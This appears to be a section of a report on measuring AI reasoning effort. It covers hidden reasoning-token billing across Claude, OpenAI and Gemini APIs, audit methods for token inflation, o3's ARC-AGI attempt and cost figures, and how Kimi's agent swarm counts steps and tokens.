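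A higher setting lets the model work longer on every problem, but the longest of several attempts at one problem isn't necessarily the most likely to be right. When the setting stays the same, an attempt may run long because the model made a mistake early and never recovered.

The relation between length and accuracy also differs between models. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose 11 points as its token use rose from 1,603 to 4,692 per problem. Kimi K2.6 averaged 42,243 tokens per problem to reach the accuracy GPT-5.5 had at 1,603. That is well above what GPT-5.5 used at its highest setting, so a count that is average for Kimi would indicate enormous effort from GPT-5.5.

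OckBench reports an experiment comparing two models of the same size and design. One is a version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to follow instructions. The other blends the weights of a version trained to reason at length with those of the instruction-following version, in a 60:40 ratio. On the mathematics problems, the two wrote almost the same amount, but the instruction-following version solved 13.5% with an average of 11,859 tokens, and the blend solved 20% with an average of 12,092.

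## What commercial APIs show, report and bill when reasoning is hidden

Outsiders can't read most of what closed models write, so token counts for those models come largely from the providers. Developers reach these models through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving responses. Claude usually reasons before answering, and the API response then contains one block for the reasoning and one for the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes two main settings for the reasoning block. Under "summarized", the block contains a summary that a different model wrote. Under "omitted", the default on Opus 4.7 and later models, it contains no readable text.

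No setting returns the reasoning itself, and several recent models may refuse to write it out in the answer if asked. The block carries an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer's software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it.

Anthropic bills the full reasoning as output whether the summary is returned or omitted, and the summary itself is free, so omitting it makes the answer arrive sooner but doesn't save money. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 348 output tokens, 312 of them reasoning. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that output would cost about 1.4 cents, including roughly 1.2 cents for reasoning the developer can't read.

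Recent Claude models also keep the hidden reasoning from earlier turns in their context, and Anthropic bills it as input. The same guide shows the usage records of a three-question conversation with Claude Opus 5.5. Uncached input rose from 15 tokens in the first request to 1,062 in the second. The first answer's 1,033 output tokens and a short new question account for the increase, so all of that output, visible or hidden, apparently came back as input.

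### Four counts for one response

A single response can have four different token counts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, reproduce the record of a call in which o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, solved a textbook problem about a ship's speed.

| Count | What it covers | The o4-mini call |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Every token the model produced | Known only to OpenAI |
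| Reported | The output total in the usage record | 2,950 |
| Billed | The output tokens OpenAI charges for | 2,950 |
| Recountable | What a tokenizer finds in the visible text | About 326 |

The record lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 are reasoning and 326 are the answer. Counting only the visible text would miss 89% of the reported output. The user cannot confirm that the model actually generated 2,950 tokens.

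Even the 326 is approximate. According to OpenAI, its models generate formatting tokens to mark the boundaries of messages and tool calls. These count as output but don't appear in the text, and the usage record may not list them separately. In the OpenAI forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage*, a user describes asking a model to say hello world. The reply, "Hello, world!", is four tokens long, but the API reported 214 output tokens, including 192 for reasoning. Formatting probably accounts for the other 18.

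Summaries of the reasoning make recounting tokens even harder. Their text is visible, but the model under test didn't write it, and its length isn't necessarily proportional to the length of the reasoning it replaces.

A test report that gives only the token budget set in the request, such as 10,000 reasoning tokens, doesn't show how many tokens the model used either. Some older Claude models accept a reasoning budget, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls it a target, and Claude may stop well before reaching it. Google warns that its Gemini models may go over or under their budgets.

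### How OpenAI and Google report reasoning

All three companies charge for reasoning that they don't show, but their usage records differ.

| | Claude | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning in the response | No | No | No |
| Summary of the reasoning | On request for recent models | On request | On request |
| Main output count | Includes reasoning | Includes reasoning | Excludes reasoning |
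| Separate reasoning count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output tokens billed | Main count | Main count | Main count plus reasoning count |

The difference in Gemini's main count has already caused errors in two tools, although Gemini's reports were accurate. In *llm-gemini 0.19.1*, Willison (2025) corrected his tool, which had recorded only the main count for Gemini's reasoning models and so understated the billed output. The programming tool Aider needed a similar fix, and its published cost of $6.32 for running a benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong.

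Google's OpenAI-compatible interface can omit the separate reasoning count. A user's Gemini 2.5 Pro record in the forum thread *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility* shows 758 prompt tokens, 102 completion tokens and a total of 1,725. The remaining 865 tokens are almost certainly reasoning. Subtracting the prompt from the total gives 967 output tokens, more than nine times the reported completion count.

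OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a "pro" mode, which does more work on a request. OpenAI adds up all the model work behind the final answer and bills the total at the model's standard rates. This total is a better guide to the amount of work than the answer's length, but it doesn't indicate how much of the work happened in sequence.

By default, GPT-5.6 models keep available reasoning from earlier turns in their context, while earlier OpenAI models drop it. A GPT-5.6 model and an earlier model can therefore process different amounts of text even when the visible conversation is identical.

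### What a count of visible text misses

Recounting every model's visible text with the same tokenizer would remove tokenizer differences, but it would introduce a larger error wherever reasoning is hidden. In a hypothetical example, three models each generate 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. The first, an open model, shows its reasoning and answer, the second shows a 400-token summary and its answer, and the third shows only its answer, so their visible counts are 3,300, 700 and 300. The third model would appear to use one-eleventh as many tokens as the first, although all three generated the same number.

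Multiplying the visible text by a fixed factor doesn't solve the problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured the ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer token | Answer's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 38.7 | 2.5% |
| o3 | 25.4 | 3.8% |
| o3-mini | 46.3 | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 25.0 | 3.8% |

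By these ratios, counting only the answers would understate o3-mini's output by a factor of 47 and o4-mini's by a factor of 26. Single requests can also be far from the average. In the call about the ship, o4-mini used only eight reasoning tokens per answer token, so multiplying its 326-token answer by 26 would give about 8,500 tokens, nearly three times the reported total.

The ratios come from 2025 models and don't carry over to current ones. Models also differ widely in how much they write on the same problem, so a correction factor would need new measurements for each model, effort setting and kind of task. Those measurements would also have to come from reported counts.

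### When the reported count is wrong

Reported counts include hidden reasoning, but users have to rely on the provider to count correctly. In July 2026, Ben_B (2026) described what looked like a serious counting fault in *Gpt-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Ben_B runs chess games between language models and had asked GPT-5.6 Terra for a single move. The answer was four characters long, and the usage record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens in total.

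The response contained 41 separate pieces of reasoning, and the output count seemed to add the running total again after each piece. Suppose a model reasons in three pieces of 500 tokens. The correct count is 1,500. The faulty one would also add 500, then 1,000, then 1,500, for a total of 4,500. With R reasoning tokens in k equal pieces and V tokens of visible answer, the pattern is

reported output ≈ V + R + R × (k + 1) / 2

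A second user then ran a request that used 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven pieces and produced a four-token answer. The formula gives 18,124, exactly the number the API reported. In another of this user's runs, the model stopped at a limit of 16,384 output tokens, but the record showed 273,250, far more than the limit would have let it generate.

OpenAI billed Ben_B for the inflated count. Output charges for two GPT-5.6 models came to about $320, but would have been roughly $36 if OpenAI had charged only for the listed reasoning and the visible answers. For the chess move, the model probably generated about 21,000 tokens, but OpenAI reported and billed 466,818. An outsider could independently count only four. OpenAI staff asked for the request records and passed the case to a specialist team.

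The two users' logs are strong evidence of an accounting error. They aren't evidence of deliberate overcharging, and a provider trying to hide an inflated total would be unlikely to print the correct reasoning count beside it. The users could find the error only because two numbers in the same record disagreed. If both had been too high by the same factor, Ben_B would have seen a surprisingly high reasoning count for a chess move and had little way to disprove it.

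Artificial Analysis relies on the providers' own token counts, which include hidden reasoning. When a provider reports no count, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* calls for counting the tokens in the response text. This works when all the output is visible, but it would miss any hidden reasoning.

Until November 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis counted output in its speed tests with a single OpenAI tokenizer, which measured every model's text in the same unit. The new rule brings tokenizer differences back into the results. If two models produce the same text in the same time, the one that splits it into 30% more tokens now scores 30% higher in tokens per second. Reported counts are still better for measuring effort, because hidden reasoning can be more than 90% of the output, while differences between tokenizers usually change a count for English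 or code by tens of percent.

Artificial Analysis also tests through separate anonymous accounts to check that providers don't give its requests special treatment. These tests wouldn't expose a counting error that affects every customer, since the anonymous accounts would show the same wrong number as its regular ones.

### Attempts to audit hidden tokens

A provider could also inflate its counts on purpose. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun and colleagues argue that providers have the motive and the opportunity, because they profit from each billed token and control the only record of it. The paper describes two methods, reporting tokens that the model never generated and padding the reasoning with useless text. Neither the argument nor the auditing experiments show that any provider has cheated, since the argument is about incentives and the experiments use simulated fraud.

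*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that lets a third party check hidden reasoning without reading all of it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It converts every token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, using a program that the auditor chooses. It then computes a hash of each token's embeddings, a short code that changes if the data change. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single code remains. Once the provider has given this code to the auditor, it can't alter the embeddings without changing the code.

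When a user requests a CoIn audit, the auditor asks for the embeddings of some randomly chosen tokens, along with the hashes needed to recompute the final code. If the result matches, those tokens were in the list. This guards against a provider that reports more tokens than its list contains, but it doesn't detect padding. To detect padding, CoIn uses small neural networks that score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. The audit begins with 30% of the blocks and checks more if the first ones fail.

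Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, in medicine, programming, mathematics and general problems. They padded the texts with random tokens, repeated material, reasoning from other problems or passages on similar subjects. The better of two CoIn versions detected 94.7% of padded responses on average when the padding quadrupled the reasoning token count. When the padding increased the count by only 10%, detection fell to 40.1%.

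Genuine reasoning can also fail the test. Used alone, the comparison of blocks with answers wrongly flagged about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes detours that contribute nothing to the answer. Auditing many responses could make up for weak detection of light padding, but only if unpadded responses fail much less often than padded ones. CoIn also relies on the provider to build the list and answer the auditor's requests.

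Wang and colleagues' alternative, PALACE, needs nothing from the provider at the time of the audit. It estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the visible answer, then compares the estimate with the reported count. The provider must first release examples that include the full reasoning, from which a small language model learns to predict reasoning lengths, with separate adjustments for each subject. Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter estimator and for a simple neural network that used only the lengths of the question and answer.

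| Subject | Correct, using lengths only | Correct, PALACE | PALACE's error in the total over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.9% | 88.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 27.1% | 63.8% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 45.0% | 58.4% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 45.0% | 59.7% | 16.7% |

PALACE learned something from the content of the text, but more than a third of its estimates outside the general questions were off by at least 33%, so it can't reliably detect a 20% overcount on one request. Totals over many requests are more accurate because estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. A ninefold error like the one in Ben_B's bills would be easy to detect if the estimator had suitable training examples.

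The training examples in this experiment came from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output, whose reasoning can be inspected. An auditor of a closed model would have to trust examples released by the provider, and would probably need new ones for each new model or effort setting. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that such audits, including CoIn and PALACE, can miss large overcounts because their evidence comes from the provider under audit.

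## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI with 6 and 1,024 attempts

Even an accurate token total doesn't show whether a model made one long attempt at a task or many short ones. In a December 2024 test of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the testers published both the attempt and token counts, so readers can calculate the average tokens per attempt. They used ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

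ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested a preview version of o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles and 400 public ones. OpenAI chose the two compute levels, 6 and 1,024 attempts per puzzle. The table shows results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and adds the average length of an attempt, which is the total number of tokens divided by the total number of attempts across all puzzles.

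| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per attempt | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 | – |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 | – |

On the semi-private puzzles, the larger run made 171 times as many attempts as the smaller one and used 170 times as many tokens. The attempts were no longer than in the smaller run, so nearly all the extra tokens came from making more attempts. ARC Prize put the larger run's compute at about 172 times that of the smaller run. The share of unsolved puzzles fell by about half.

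On the public puzzles, however, if o3 really made 1,024 attempts at each one, the average attempt was only half as long as in the six-attempt run. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. The system may have stopped early on some puzzles, which would make 1,024 the maximum number of attempts per puzzle.

The times are also hard to interpret. The larger run took about eleven times as long per puzzle for 170 times the tokens, so many attempts must have run at once. But the smaller run's 1.3 minutes per puzzle is very short, because even with all six attempts running in parallel, each would have had to generate more than 700 tokens per second. Perhaps a single "sample" included parallel work, or perhaps ARC Prize ran several puzzles at once and divided the total time by the number of puzzles.

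### Two revisions of the cost

ARC Prize had no official price for o3, so it borrowed the prices of other models and changed its estimate twice. Willison recorded the original figure for the smaller run on the public puzzles, $6,677, which works out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. Multiplying the semi-private token totals by each price gives:

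| Price used | Per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Sherwood News reported the first revision as a rise from about $3,400 to as much as $30,000 per puzzle, though the runs hadn't changed. ARC Prize's table mixes two of the prices because it still lists the smaller public run at its o1-pro figure of $66,772. At the o3-pro price, that run would cost about $8,900.

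After this test, ARC Prize made cost or another measure of efficiency a required part of its results. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The price per token used in the calculation can determine whether a system qualifies. At $60 or $80 per million tokens, the six-attempt run on the semi-private puzzles would have been well under the limit, but at $600 it would have cost about $20,100. A cost calculated this way also excludes any tokens missing from the count.

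### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a puzzle has the same chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt (p) | With 6 attempts | With 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 64% |
| 1% | 5.9% | over 99.9% |
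| 5% | 26.5% | over 99.9% |
| 21% | 75.7% | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts help most on puzzles that the model rarely solves. If it has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, six attempts will probably all fail, while 1,024 will almost certainly include a success.

The last row happens to match o3's score with six attempts. If o3 had a 21% chance of solving each semi-private puzzle on every attempt, and the system always recognised a correct answer, 1,024 attempts should have solved essentially all of them. It solved 87.5%. Part of the shortfall surely comes from differences between puzzles. Attempts by one model also share the same weaknesses. If the model misreads a certain kind of pattern every time, p is close to zero for puzzles with that pattern, and a thousand more attempts add almost nothing. The rest may come from puzzles where o3 found the right answer but submitted another.

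### Picking one answer from many

The simplest way to choose is to take the most common answer, which works well if correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ. But suppose 30% of attempts at a puzzle are correct, 40% make the same mistake and the rest all differ. Among 1,024 attempts, the correct grid gets about 307 votes and the mistaken one about 410, so voting almost always gives the wrong answer, even though a single attempt would be right 30% of the time.

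A verifier, a program or another model that checks answers, can find a correct answer that most attempts missed, but its own errors then limit the system's accuracy. If 1% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones, it will accept about 10 correct answers and 20 wrong ones out of 1,024 attempts. A system that picks among these at random is right only about a third of the time, even though at least one of them is almost certainly correct.

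ARC Prize didn't report how OpenAI chose among o3's attempts. Chollet suspected that o3 searches through possible lines of reasoning, guided by an evaluator model. He warned that such an evaluator can make mistakes on unfamiliar problems, because nobody can run a solution written in ordinary language to see whether it works.

Solutions written as code avoid part of this problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in which independent agents write and test programs that transform the grids. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. A program that fails on the example pairs is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still have the wrong rule for the new grid.

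In mathematics, a system can keep one success out of many attempts because others can check the proof. According to a write-up quoted on Hacker News, GPT-6 Astra solved five of 68 open problems at least once. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 in computing, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Comparing the five solutions with the cost of the benchmark run alone would understate the spending by a factor of eleven.

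### One long attempt at the same token total

The larger o3 run used about 57 million tokens per semi-private puzzle. In principle, a model could generate them all in one chain of reasoning. The comparison below assumes that each attempt generates 100 tokens per second and that all the short attempts run at once.

| | One long attempt | 1,024 short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 57 million | 57 million |
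| Forward passes in sequence | 57 million | about 56,000 |
| Elapsed time | 6.6 days | 9 minutes |
| Fresh starts | 1 | 1,024 |

A token count doesn't show the difference between the two columns. The long attempt could build on its earlier results and return to an abandoned idea with new information, but it could also spend days on a mistake from the first hour. The short attempts would try many different openings without learning from one another. The amount of computation would differ too, since attention takes more computation per token as the context grows. No current model could hold 57 million tokens in its context window, so a real system would have to condense its notes as it worked.

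Long attempts also risk returning no answer. When ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 at high effort, it got answers for only 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles, because most of the other requests failed or timed out. Losing an attempt this way matters more to a system that makes only one per puzzle than to a system that makes a thousand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) also found that, on puzzles o3 solved at both medium and high effort, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers.

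The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, far below the preview's 75.7% with six attempts. That gap doesn't measure the benefit of repeated attempts. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model with less compute available per task, and that the preview had been trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

### Parallel work in commercial products

Several companies now sell this kind of extra work as a product setting, and some disclose more about it than others. For pro mode, OpenAI adds up the model work behind an answer and bills the total at standard rates. Pro mode is separate from the effort setting, so a developer can combine pro mode with low effort or standard mode with high effort. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many attempts pro mode makes or whether they run in parallel. If pro mode does discard attempts, the billing rule suggests that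 the total includes them, but OpenAI doesn't state this in its documentation.

Older pro models still have their own prices. OpenAI's *o3-pro* describes the model as a version of o3 with more compute and lists it at $80 per million output tokens, ten times o3's price at the time of o3-pro's release. Extra compute can therefore appear as a higher price per token in an old pro model and as a higher token count in a new one. A chart comparing their token counts would show a jump partly caused by the change in billing.

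xAI is more explicit. According to xAI's *Multi Agent*, a request to its Grok 4.20 multi-agent model starts either 4 or 16 agents, and a leader agent combines their findings. These agents discuss the question and may divide it up, so they aren't independent attempts in the sense of the formula. xAI bills the input, output and reasoning tokens of every agent, including those whose work never reaches the answer. By default it returns only the leader's tool calls and final response, so the developer pays for the other agents' text without seeing it.

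In xAI's interface, the number of agents is controlled by a setting with the same name as the reasoning effort setting on other models. "Low" and "medium" start 4 agents, while "high" and "xhigh" start 16. Two test reports could both list a model at high effort even if the setting lengthened a single chain of reasoning in one and quadrupled the number of agents in the other.

The reseller APIYI measured how much this can add to a bill. It sent an ordinary prompt of about 40 tokens to an early beta version of the model, and the recorded usage was 39,263 prompt tokens and 9,997 completion tokens. Almost all of the billed input was traffic between agents or fixed instructions. The fixed instructions alone took roughly 3,900 tokens on even the simplest request.

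Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also ran several agents at once, according to a comparison by TechTarget. Google sold it through a $249.99 monthly subscription but charged by the token for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think subscribers therefore couldn't tell from their bill how many attempts or tokens went into an answer.

People who run a system on their own hardware can count the attempts it discards. Frieder's software makes this possible by recording the exact token sequences on the server. The contest he entered also limits hardware and running time, and these limits cover every attempt, whether or not the system uses its result. His ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics chips in twelve hours.

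### ARC-AGI scores after the o3 test

Newer models reach o3's scores for far less money. On the original benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at low effort for $0.67 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. o3 scored slightly lower, 87.5%, for an estimated $4,560. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% and cost $2.33 per puzzle.

The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model ARC Prize (2025) had verified, scoring 37.6% at $2.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% on the contest's private test and the winner reached 91.25%.

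ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model keeps, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% and cost $26,098. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, its best score was 99.9% and cost $18,817. On games it solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the second. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without it.

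When the harness preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's total cost fell at every higher effort setting, from $23,457 with reasoning off to $17,332 at maximum. Reasoning more before each move probably reduced the number of moves, and therefore the number of calls to the model.

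## What counts as a step in Kimi's agent swarm

In Moonshot AI's agent swarm, introduced with the Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026, a main agent divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. By contrast, o3 tried to solve the whole puzzle in each of its attempts at an ARC-AGI puzzle. A step count for a swarm run could cover the main agent alone, the longest chain of dependent steps or all the agents together, and these totals can differ more than a hundredfold.

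*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes two tools that the main agent uses to run sub-agents. The first creates a sub-agent with a name and standing instructions. The second gives a sub-agent a task, and the main agent can call it many times at once. Each sub-agent searches, browses or runs code in its own context and then returns a single message, so the main agent doesn't see the full record of the work. In one demonstration, the main agent had to build a web page from 32 videos containing 24 hours of video game footage. It created 32 sub-agents, each of which analysed one video. It then read their notes and created nine more sub-agents to cut clips.

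The advertised limits are hard to interpret. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 "tool calls" in one place and 1,500 "coordinated steps" in another. In April, the company's *Kimi K2.6* raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Its help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, adds that the main agent "oversees 15 steps". If the sub-agents share the 4,000 steps equally, each takes about 13. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that each of the 300 sub-agents takes 4,000 steps, which would make 1.2 million in total.

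The K2.6 announcement also describes a programming job with more than 4,000 tool calls over 12 hours, or about one every 11 seconds. A single agent could use each result to decide on its next call, while a swarm of 300 agents working in parallel could finish the same number of steps with each agent taking only about 14.

### The Critical Steps formula

The Kimi Team measures the length of that chain in "critical steps". It divides a run into stages, and at each stage the main agent either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents and waits for them.

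critical steps = Σ_t (M_t + max_i S_t,i)

M_t is the number of steps the main agent takes at stage t, usually one. S_t,i is the number of steps sub-agent i takes at that stage, and the formula includes only the largest of these. If the main agent launches no sub-agents, the second term is zero.

Suppose the main agent takes one step to launch ten sub-agents, and each takes 20 steps. The table compares this run with three others.

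| Run | Main agent's steps | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sub-agents taking 20 steps each | 1 | 21 | 201 |
| Ten sub-agents, one taking 101 steps and nine taking 11 each | 1 | 102 | 201 |
| A hundred sub-agents taking 20 steps each | 1 | 21 | 2,001 |
| One agent working alone | 201 | 201 | 201 |

The second run has the same total as the first but takes much longer, because nine sub-agents finish early and the main agent has to wait for the tenth. The third does ten times as much work as the first with the same number of critical steps. Critical steps therefore measure waiting time, while total steps come closer to measuring work.

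Even as a measure of time, the formula is approximate because it treats all steps as equally long. One sub-agent might load 20 short web pages while another takes five steps and writes thousands of tokens at each. The second could easily finish last, but the formula would count the first one's steps.

### Training against useless sub-agents

Moonshot trained the main agent by reinforcement learning and left the sub-agents unchanged. If both had learned at once, a failed task wouldn't have shown whether the plan or its execution was at fault. The reward had three parts:

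reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first part counters what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the main agent falls back on working alone. Rewarding the use of sub-agents in itself can lead to the opposite problem, spurious parallelism, in which the main agent launches many of them without dividing the task sensibly. The second part discourages this by rewarding finished subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fell to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

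Training also limited critical steps instead of total steps, so launching more sub-agents helped only if it shortened the longest branch. This limit doesn't penalize a sub-agent that repeats another's search and finishes no later, because it adds no critical steps. The share of finished subtasks wouldn't reveal the repetition either, since a pointless task can be easy to finish.

### How much the swarm helped

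On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. Much of that gain probably came from having more room for text. When the single agent could discard its history each time it grew too long, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The gap was similar for K2.6, which scored 83.2% as a single agent that could discard its history and 86.3% as a swarm. The help page gives much lower BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for a swarm, but doesn't describe the setup.

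On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts from many sources, the swarm raised K2.5's score from 72.7% to 79.0%. It also reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the advantage grew as the target rose. The launch post gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps, so the time saving may partly reflect how Moonshot counted steps.

The Kimi Team doesn't report how many tokens or total steps the swarm needed for these gains. A swarm task finishes sooner than an ordinary agent task but, according to the help page, uses several times as many credits. A fairer comparison would give both sides equal resources. *s³* (2026), a study of training small models to work in teams, compares 128 teams of four with 512 agents working alone and gives each agent the same token allowance, so both sides have the same total allowance.

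Running more sub-agents at once doesn't guarantee a larger time saving. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as main agents on eight kinds of task, with the same pool of models available as sub-agents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Higher spending generally improved results in mathematics and file downloading, but not in most of the other tasks. Because the sub-agents came from a shared pool, the benchmark tested K2.5's planning, not Moonshot's complete swarm.

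Newer Kimi models haven't raised the advertised limits. The swarm now runs on Kimi K3, released in July, and Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* still lists 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. K3's context window holds a million tokens, about four times as many as K2.6's. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives a BrowseComp score of 90.4% with the full window and no trimming of the history. That is higher than the K2.6 swarm's score, but the card gives no swarm result for K3, so it doesn't show how much a swarm would add. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the last phase of training.

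### How benchmarks define and cap a step

Single agents raise a similar problem, because testers set step limits without agreeing on what a step is. Moonshot used a limit of 100 in several tests of its own models:

| Test | What counts toward the limit | Limit | Several actions in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, each K2.5 sub-agent | Tool calls | 100 | Count separately |
| OSWorld-Verified and WebArena, K2.5 | Replies, each with a thought, an action and code | 100 | Count once |
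| MCP-Atlas, K3 | "Turns", with no definition | 100 | Not stated |

OSWorld-Verified and WebArena test whether a model can operate a computer and use websites. The code in each reply controls the mouse and keyboard, and one block can contain several clicks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of outside tools.

An agent that makes five searches in every reply reaches a 100-step limit after 20 replies if each search counts as a step, but it can make 500 searches if only replies count. The amount of work in a tool call also varies, because Kimi's search tool accepts several queries in one call.

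The definitions of a step also conflict within the swarm. For its test limits, the Kimi Team counts every tool call as a step, and it limited the main agent to 15 steps on BrowseComp. Under that rule, the main agent could assign at most 15 tasks, since each call assigns a task to only one sub-agent. The Critical Steps formula usually counts the launch of a whole group as one main step, so 15 steps could launch hundreds of sub-agents. If a main agent with 15 steps can direct 300 sub-agents, the help page must use something like the second definition.

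A step limit is also a poor measure of how much a model may write. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, K2.5 could use tools for up to 30 steps of 24,000 tokens each, or 720,000 tokens at most. K2.6's image tests with Python allowed up to 50 steps of 65,536 tokens each, or about 3.3 million. The step limit rose by two thirds, while the maximum number of tokens more than quadrupled.

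The harness can also change the count. In several of Moonshot's programming tests, K3 ran in Kimi Code, the Claude models in Claude Code, and OpenAI's models in Codex. One turn in Codex can include hundreds of tool calls, so the same number of turns could involve very different amounts of activity in different harnesses.

### Why tokens grow faster than steps

Many harnesses, like the one in Codex, resend the whole transcript at every step. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each step adds d tokens of output and tool results, the first call has P input tokens, the second P + d, and the last of n calls P + (n − 1)d. Adding these up gives

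total input tokens = nP + d × n(n − 1)/2

If the initial prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the input over 100 steps totals 5.45 million tokens. The last prompt contains only 104,000 tokens, so about 98% of the input is text repeated from earlier prompts. Doubling the steps to 200 raises the total to 20.9 million, nearly four times as much.

If the model makes several tool calls per reply, it rereads earlier text less often. Making the same 100 calls in 20 replies, each adding 5,000 tokens, would reduce the total from 5.45 million tokens to 1.05 million, even though the amount of new text is nearly the same. A benchmark that counts tool calls would give both runs 100 steps.

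Dividing the work among sub-agents has a similar effect. In the earlier example, ten sub-agents took 20 steps each. If each starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step, together they process 2.9 million input tokens. One agent taking all 200 steps would process 20.9 million. This estimate leaves out the main agent's prompts and assumes that the sub-agents don't duplicate work.

### What caching changes

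Caching doesn't change the number of input tokens in such a run, but it makes most of them much cheaper. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives prices of $3.00 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, and a cache hit rate above 90% in programming work. At those prices, the input for the 100-step run would cost:

| Caching | New tokens | Cached tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
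| None | 5.45 million | 0 | $16.35 |
| 90% of input | 545,000 | 4.9 million | $3.11 |
| All repeated text | 104,000 | 5.35 million | $1.92 |

All three runs have 100 steps and 5.45 million input tokens, but with no caching the provider processes 52 times as many tokens from scratch as with perfect caching. Even in the last row, repeated text accounts for $1.60 of the $1.92.

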